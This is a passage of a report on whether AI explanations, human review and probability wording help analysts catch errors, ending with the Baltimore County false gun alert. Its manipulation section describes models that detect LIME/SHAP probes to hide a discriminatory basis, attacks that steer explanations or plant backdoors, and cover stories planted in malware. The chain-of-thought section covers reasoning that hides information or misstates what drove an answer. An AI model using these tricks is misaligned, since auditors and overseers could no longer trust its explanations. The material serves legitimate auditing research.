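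SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For each feature, it averages the change in the model's output when that feature is added, over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose a detector gives a 10% probability of malware when a program has neither of two features, 20% with encryption only, 30% with keystroke recording only and 90% with both. Encryption adds 10 points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, an average of 35. Keystroke recording adds 20 or 70, an average of 45. The two averages add up to 80 points, the whole rise from 10% to 90%. With many features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP usually uses a sample or a shortcut to calculate the averages.

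Two other methods use the internal workings of a neural network. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference input to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature along the way. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal signals for the two inputs directly.

LIME and SHAP both query the model about altered copies of an input, and in network security many of these copies could not exist. For example, a copy might have a shortest packet that is longer than its longest one. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) considered two models that give the same answers for every valid input, and so behave identically in use. They proved that a method that queries only valid inputs will explain both models identically, while one that also queries impossible inputs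 may explain them differently.

### Attribution methods on intrusion data

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the four methods on four collections of network traffic, each in a standard version and in one that followed the rules of network protocols more closely. One of their tests replaced important features with average values and measured how well a feature's stated importance matched its effect on the score. A perfect match would be 1 and no relationship would be 0. These are the averages for a neural network:

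| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

LIME came last in both versions, while the methods in second and third place swapped positions. The test is imperfect because replacing a feature with its average can also create an impossible connection. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* warns that deletion tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

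LIME's apparent stability was also misleading. In 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, standard LIME listed the same top features on every run, giving an overlap score of 1. The protocol-aware version averaged 0.575 in those six. That version removed impossible inputs but also chose its altered copies differently, so the drop is not entirely due to the removal. Still, the result shows that a perfect stability score can depend on how a tester sets up LIME.

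Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested 2,000 cases on another type of neural network and found DeepLIFT more faithful than SHAP. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found LIME and SHAP much less stable than DeepLIFT, though on financial data. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared attributions with provably correct explanations and found an average rank correlation of only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The provably correct explanations only mark each feature as included or not, which limits how high the correlation could be, but some of LIME's correlations were strongly negative, as low as −0.70.

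The methods also disagree with each other. When LIME and SHAP explained the same neural network on one of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets, their rankings had a correlation of −0.14. An analyst who saw only one explanation could not tell that the other method gave different reasons.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether an explanation pointed to a feature that someone had altered, which is close to what an analyst looking for manipulation needs. Standard LIME ranked the altered feature first 6% of the time and in the top three 20% of the time. The protocol-aware version raised these figures to 15% and 38%, so an analyst using it would still usually check the wrong feature first.

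Speed matters too. Protocol-aware LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation and DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds. At those speeds, one computer would need 63 hours with LIME or 15 minutes with DeepLIFT to explain the 134,000 alerts from the Illinois operations centre's busiest day.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A language model can explain an answer in words, either in a justification or in a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

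- The model has in effect settled on an answer, and the text only justifies it. A tester can add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- Writing the text helps the model reach the answer, but the words don't reflect the computation. A tester can remove or alter steps and see whether the answer changes.
- The choice of words carries hidden information. A tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse.

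None of the three leading American developers reports a full set of these tests. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

Tests with cues go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. He added hints, such as the answer a user supposedly preferred, to 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning at rates ranging from 40% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

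The figures depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. The gap between reasoning traces and final answers is larger and matters more to analysts. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. An analyst who receives only a short justification, such as the 50-word reasons in Elastic's system, may therefore miss an influence that the full reasoning would have revealed.

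Tests that remove steps from a model's reasoning seem to give worse results, but a low score shows that the text was unnecessary, not that it was false. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, and most models' answers rarely depended on any single sentence. A model may not need written reasoning to tell whether a film review is positive, and when two sentences make the same point, removing either one changes nothing. On school mathematics, where the steps matter more, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps were necessary.

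Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a more practical test: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, another language model, sees a question and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

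If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health and income, the reduction in errors ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers also improved predictions more than explanations by stronger outside models that had given the same answers.

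However, 5–15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it had stated, though clear and plausible, did not govern its choices. A developer can learn a lot about a model by reading thousands of such explanations, but an analyst with one alert can't tell whether its explanation is misleading.

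### How explanations can be manipulated

A model can be built to hide its real basis for a verdict from the methods used to explain it. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that they could make LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations, according to *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026). Both methods test a model on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike real cases, and a model can learn to recognise them. For example, a border agency could buy a screening model that judges real travellers by nationality but uses a harmless rule, such as length of stay, for the artificial travellers that LIME generates. LIME would then report that nationality played no part.

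This attack exploits the gap in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' proof, since the dishonest model and an honest one differ only on inputs that never occur. Restricting the queries to valid inputs makes the deception harder but doesn't rule it out, because an input can satisfy every written rule and still be unusual enough for a model to detect it as a probe. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their method against such an attacker.

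An outsider who controls only the input can change the explanation while the verdict stays the same. If E(x) is the explanation for input x and v(x) is the verdict, the attacker tries to

maximise D(E(x′), E(x)) subject to v(x′) = v(x), d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ W

where D measures the difference between two explanations, and the other limits are the same as for evasion: the change must be small and the file must still work. Suppose a detector correctly flags a malicious program for recording keystrokes. The author alters it until the explanation points to a compression tool that many legitimate programs use. The alarm still sounds, but an analyst who reads the explanation may dismiss it as false. A check that looks only for changed verdicts would miss the attack.

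Attackers can also change the verdict and the explanation together, or install a backdoor whose trigger controls the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite research on both kinds of attack. A good stability score does not show that an explanation would survive an attack, because ordinary stability tests make small random changes, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging change.

Language models give attackers a simpler way to mislead analysts. Choi and colleagues planted a cover story about a security product in malware, which provided a ready-made explanation for the program's behaviour. If a model repeats such a story as its reason for clearing the file, the explanation may be faithful, but the analyst is reading the attacker's words as the system's assessment.

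### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. The 205 participants, recruited from a US university and an online work platform, each saw 40 exam-style questions in random order, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in a variety of styles, and the researchers discarded the least convincing. After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

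Overall, participants trusted the correct answers more, but only by 0.37 points. The difference varied greatly:

| Group of ratings | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
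| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Participants based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and for these the difference of 0.06 points was not statistically significant. They probably relied on the explanation most when they didn't know the answer, so many of these ratings come from such cases. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, by 0.20 points. The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, much like a professional threat report.

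The experiment can't show how much of this trust the explanations created, because nobody saw a wrong answer without one. Correct answers also always came with honest explanations, so the effects of the answer and the explanation are hard to separate. Participants rated their trust but didn't have to act on it, and they weren't security professionals. The results do show that people without relevant knowledge could hardly distinguish a good explanation from a persuasive false one.

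### Experiments with ordinary explanations

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions even when nobody designed them to deceive. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

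Cohen and colleagues found the opposite with verbal logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They divided 80 people into four groups and gave each person ten questions, on which the AI was right six times:

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Final answers correct | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
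| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, probably because the whole argument was on the page and readers could check each step against the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check. But the two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not be the only cause of the difference. Even with the best explanations, participants left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

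Access to the evidence can matter more than the explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. Overall, they used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

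The explanations changed how people used the evidence. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Participants with an explanation made no worse decisions in this experiment, but the explanations came with documents that they could trust and open with one click. In earlier studies that used links to outside sources instead, only 10–28% of people followed them.

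Explanations that cite evidence seem to be the most useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. The teams gave an answer, saw two AI suggestions with explanations and then made a final choice. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. But players also responded to superficial features. Quotations were a good predictor of which explanation players would choose, while coherent reasoning was a better predictor of whether the AI was right. Only grounding in evidence was among the strongest predictors of both.

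The researchers observed these choices but did not assign explanations at random. The better AI partners may have written better explanations, so the 12% may not be entirely due to the citations.

The best explanation may also depend on how much the user already trusts the system. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers showed doctors reasons why the AI might be wrong when trust was high and reasons in its favour when trust was low. Across experiments with doctors and laypeople, such measures cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. But participants reported their trust after every case, and the researchers could not reliably infer it from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, while security analysts often wait weeks for it.

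### What a checker needs from an explanation

These experiments suggest that explanations work better when they lead to specific evidence that the checker can open easily and knows enough to judge. A written argument can also help if the checker can verify each step. None of the experiments involved security analysts handling real alerts, so it is uncertain how far the benefits carry over to that work.

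In security work, the suspect may have written the evidence, a possibility that the experiments left out. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. An explanation that quotes a note about approved maintenance from a security log may be specific and grounded in the evidence, but it could still be false if the suspect wrote the note. The explanation should therefore show where each piece of evidence came from. A maintenance record in a system that the suspect can't edit is much stronger support than a comment in a field that the suspect filled in.

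A deletion test, in which the system classifies the case again without the text that the suspect controls, could help with individual alerts. If the verdict changes from "benign" to "malicious", it depended on what the suspect wrote, and an analyst should look for independent confirmation. This wouldn't prove an attack, because an honest employee's comment may be the only record of a legitimate reason for the activity. An unchanged verdict wouldn't prove that the case is harmless either.

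Explanations are better suited to exposing false alarms than misses. An alarm normally rests on something present in the data, such as a suspicious command, and an analyst can check whether it has an innocent purpose. When a system wrongly clears an attack, it may never have examined the decisive evidence. Tsegai and colleagues' agents dismissed some attacks after an empty search, and "No related activity found" would have been a faithful and plausible explanation for those verdicts. To catch the mistake, an analyst would need to know which logs the agent searched, what period the search covered, which records were missing, and the strongest reason to think that the alert might be real.

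## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers can misuse a system's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, which leads reviewers to accept wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the system is more reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming a false alarm. In an error of omission, the reviewer does nothing because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion can be just as harmful. In the paper's example, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it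 as civilian.

A reviewer who accepts everything adds delay but no protection, while one who overturns too much can make the results worse than the system's own. Let a be the share of the system's verdicts that are right, c the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer overturns. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × o

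Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the system's mistakes. If the system is right 90% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 5.6% of its correct verdicts. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%.

These limits change if misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. Suppose one in 1,000 of the cases that a system clears is a real threat, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. A reviewer who finds half of these threats then does more good than harm as long as they raise false alarms on less than about 5% of the harmless cases, ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time.

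### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

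In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
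| The same measure, according to its summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers only about 60% as often as the public in both sets of overall rates, though the paper does not explain why it gives two. More importantly, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where they could see enough of the aircraft to check it. The estimates adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex have 95% confidence intervals of 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely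 to be due to chance.

The last row appears to overstate how often both groups rejected good advice, because Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch to the right answer as a rejection. That count appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, since the cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret the rejections as algorithm aversion, but they acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

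Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but the label was uninformative here because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random to both kinds of adviser.

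It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI and military decision-making, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser who might know more. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but neither these scores nor knowledge of AI had a significant effect of their own.

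The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022 and came from nine countries, while the cadets took it in 2025. Only 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed it, for a small amount of course credit. The survey took them about 12 minutes, and their answers had no consequences. It also measured only errors of commission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a threat the system had missed.

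### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Its index of AI background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

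Horowitz and Kahn attribute this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, while those who know a little may trust it without recognising its limits. The differences are modest, however, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. People who switch less often could therefore have better judgement or just be more averse to AI.

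Another result gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at how often people who had done poorly in the practice rounds changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones. About half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, so following the advice did about as much harm as good. The share was nearly 70% for those with the most AI background.

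The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, so their low rate of switching fits the high-knowledge end of the curve. The West Point analysis found no significant effect of AI background, but it assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed one that rises and then falls.

People also relied less on advice when they had reason to trust their own judgment. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, while those who got none right changed theirs more than 25% of the time after AI advice.

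### Experts doing their own work

Experiments with the public may overstate automation bias among professionals. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used either paid online workers, who judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts doing unfamiliar work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. The few that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also gave experts such tasks.

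Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that motivation explains much of the difference. Online workers want to finish quickly, and people put less effort into tasks that don't matter to them. But the studies' tasks also differed in difficulty, and many of the studies that found bias used predictions about the future, which are harder to check. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of expertise. Motivation may also fade in a job that involves hundreds of similar decisions a day.

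According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. When they form a view first and then use the AI to test it, they tend to use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. A security tool that opens each alert with a verdict and a button for accepting it shows reviewers the recommendation before they have formed a view.

### Volume, time pressure and rare threats

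In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 3–4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. These rounds always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI when a case has more variables. They also warn that searching through images or text is tiring, and that tired reviewers may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Such reviewers could confirm or dismiss the threats the system flagged but would miss any it overlooked.

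At the Illinois operations centre, spending ten seconds on each alert would take 67 hours on the quietest day and 372 hours, or about 47 eight-hour shifts, on the busiest. People can therefore review only a small selection of alerts, and may have little time for each. Some of ZeroEyes' gun reviews take less time than participants were given to identify an aircraft.

Reviewers also get little practice when threats are rare. Suppose a system clears 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is an attack, and an analyst checks 200 of them at random. The analyst will see an attack about once every 50 working days. An analyst who approved every clearance without reading the alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

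A more accurate system can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. For example, a system's error rate might fall from 10% to 2% while its reviewers, now more trusting, go from catching 80% of its mistakes to 20%. Uncaught mistakes would then fall only from 2% of all verdicts to 1.6%, even though the system makes a fifth as many mistakes as before.

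Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may develop the opposite habit. In the earlier screening example, a guard would soon learn to expect a belt buckle instead of a weapon. When threats are rare, reviewers may therefore come to trust the system when it clears a case and distrust it when it raises an alarm, and both habits lead to missed threats.

The aircraft experiments could not measure these effects, because they lasted only ten rounds and the advice was wrong about half the time. An organisation could measure them in its own work by secretly mixing test attacks into the cases the system has cleared and counting how many the reviewers find. The test attacks would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

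### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Senior officials who act on intelligence usually don't examine the evidence themselves, so they depend on how analysts describe its uncertainty. After the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war, virtually all intelligence organisations adopted fixed lists of probability words with numerical ranges, according to Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?* The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British list, called the Probability Yardstick:

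| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British guidance recommends words over numbers because a figure such as 55% could seem too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. This reason is weaker when an AI system produces a well-calibrated probability. The words are also too coarse for some security decisions. In the earlier cost example, the system should clear a case below 0.05% and send one at 4% to review, but the guidance would call both a "remote chance".

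British assessments separately rate analytical confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Two analysts might both call an attack likely, one from several reliable sources and the other from a single doubtful report. The first could have high confidence in that judgement and the second only low confidence.

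"Confidence" therefore means something different in intelligence than in AI. If an image classifier is 85% confident that a building is a weapons store, that figure is a likelihood in intelligence terms, and corresponds to "highly likely" if the classifier is well calibrated. Analytical confidence would depend on things like whether anyone had tested the classifier on buildings from that region. An official who mistook the 85% for a rating of the evidence might think the case is much stronger than it is.

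Keeping likelihood and confidence separate has proved difficult. A paper from the US National Intelligence University, written in about 2019 and released in 2024, points out that many of the same factors affect both. It gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in this judgement. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, presumably because weak evidence can't support near certainty.

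A 2007 US directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, so agencies used different criteria. For example, only some considered the possibility of deception. Senior readers complained that they were confused, and in 2013 an intelligence official told analysts working on the president's daily briefing to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. According to the paper, the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports.

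### What readers understand

Official definitions of phrases like "very unlikely" help only if readers know them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

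| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up over the words | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the words | 66% | 82% |

The overlap measure is strict. A reader who answered 10–15% for "very unlikely" would score only 33%, although the whole answer is inside the official range. But readers' best estimates show the same pattern, because only 47% of those with a link to the table ever opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of just two of the eight statements.

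Numerical ranges may also help readers understand probabilities without words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical assessment that used NATO's probability terms. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw only words.

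Intelligence analysts, like other readers, can confuse probability with confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found this confusion in two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Lower confidence should mainly widen the range of probabilities a reader considers plausible, but the confidence terms affected where participants placed their estimates more than how wide they made the range.

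Participants also gave inconsistent numbers for the same words. Irwin and Mandel asked for a best estimate and upper and lower limits, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-analysts gave incoherent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". Most participants in both groups found numbers more informative than words, but the analysts were about evenly split on which they preferred. A number can still give a false sense of precision if the probability behind it is badly calibrated.

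### Reporting AI results to decision-makers

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how British analysts should present intelligence that depends partly on AI. Two UK intelligence bodies commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts, officials and other participants, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an imaginary threat to an election. The evidence included made-up results from a machine-learning classifier.

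The officials scrutinised the AI results much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could identify the cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They would use the AI results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. This caution could be algorithm aversion or a reasonable response to an unproven system. We can't tell which from the exercise, because nobody knew how accurate the fictitious classifier was. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

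Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Develop standard terms for AI-related uncertainty, and guidance on when to tell readers that AI contributed to an assessment.
- Keep the main report understandable to non-specialists, with technical details available on request.
- Identify what training analysts need, and provide it.
- Teach decision-makers and their staff the basics of AI and how organisations check it.
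- Offer short expert briefings immediately before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI.
- Accredit AI systems against minimum standards for robustness, security, transparency and the recording of bias.

They also proposed a way to simplify the technical information. Analysts would first condense measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data into two factors, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help them choose the probability term and write the statement of analytical confidence.

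A single rating is easier for busy officials to use, but it adds another meaning of "confidence" to terms that already confuse analysts and readers. A model that is moderately accurate on all cases might also get the same rating as one that is excellent on familiar cases but poor on new ones.

Hughes and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks on AI systems from their study. A rating based on past performance would not change if an adversary had altered the image or document behind today's assessment, so analysts would have to check for tampering separately.

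## What has happened when such systems were deployed?

At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, reviewers caught a system's mistake but still failed to prevent the harm. In other deployments, the problems began earlier, with where cameras were placed or how old the target data was. None of the cases below is known to have involved deliberate manipulation.

### A cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

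Baltimore County's public schools use Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that looks for firearms in footage from existing security cameras. According to *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026), the district introduced it in 2023 and had installed it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. When the software rates an object as a likely gun, Omnilert's staff check the image. If they think it could be a gun, they forward the alert to the district, where trained safety staff either validate it, which means notifying the police, or cancel it.

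On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert's software estimated a 90% probability of a firearm, according to the complaint the students later filed. The company's reviewers approved the alert. The times below come from school officials, as reported by The Baltimore Banner, except the dispatch time, which International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* took from the complaint.

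| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends out the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officers arrive |

At least six police cars came. The complaint says that many of the officers had their guns out, and that they made the four students kneel before cuffing and searching them. The officers found no gun.

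Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The complaint says one of the three officials who cancelled it was a police sergeant, so at least one person in the police department knew the object was a bag of crisps. The students' lawyers also say the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* (WMAR-2 News).

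Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general wrote that zooming in on a phone in this way "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds. Under district procedure, she was expected to deal with the central security office, which would have told her that the alert was closed.

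Uncertainty was also lost as the alert was passed on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of reporting by Ars Technica, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the officers who arrived were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the summary is right, neither the software's estimate nor the principal's doubt reached the officers, who had to decide whether to draw their guns.

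Omnilert's reviewers repeated the software's mistake, but the district's staff corrected it within two minutes. The procedure for making that correction final failed, because cancelling the alert sent a second message to the same 15 people but left the first one on their phones, where any of them could still act on it. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of the 15 overlooked it. Adding recipients makes it more likely that someone sees a real threat quickly, but also that someone acts on a false alert after it has been cancelled.

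### What the inspector general found

The inspector general concluded that the crisp packet alone had not set off the alarm. The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an item that "extended slightly beyond the fingers", and, according to Matthews, to the item's reflective surface. Omnilert's spokesperson put more emphasis on the lighting and other problems with the image. Tangermann's *An AI Mistook a Doritos Bag for a Gun* reports that he also said the image still looked like a gun to most people even after they knew it wasn't one. The student disagreed when police showed him the picture.

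These accounts describe features of the picture that could plausibly have caused the alarm, but they don't establish what the model relied on. To find out, a tester could darken the reflection or change the angle of the hand and see whether the score fell.

The inspector general also examined complaints that the software targets students of colour and found no bias because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Settling the question would require false-alarm rates for each group. The student's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called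 the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

Training was another weakness. Staff told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the district supplied no attendance logs, and the inspector general couldn't verify the claim. The inspector general also warned that schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) had already promised further steps to make sure staff understood the procedures, and it retrained administrators and police in November.

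### How often the alarms are false

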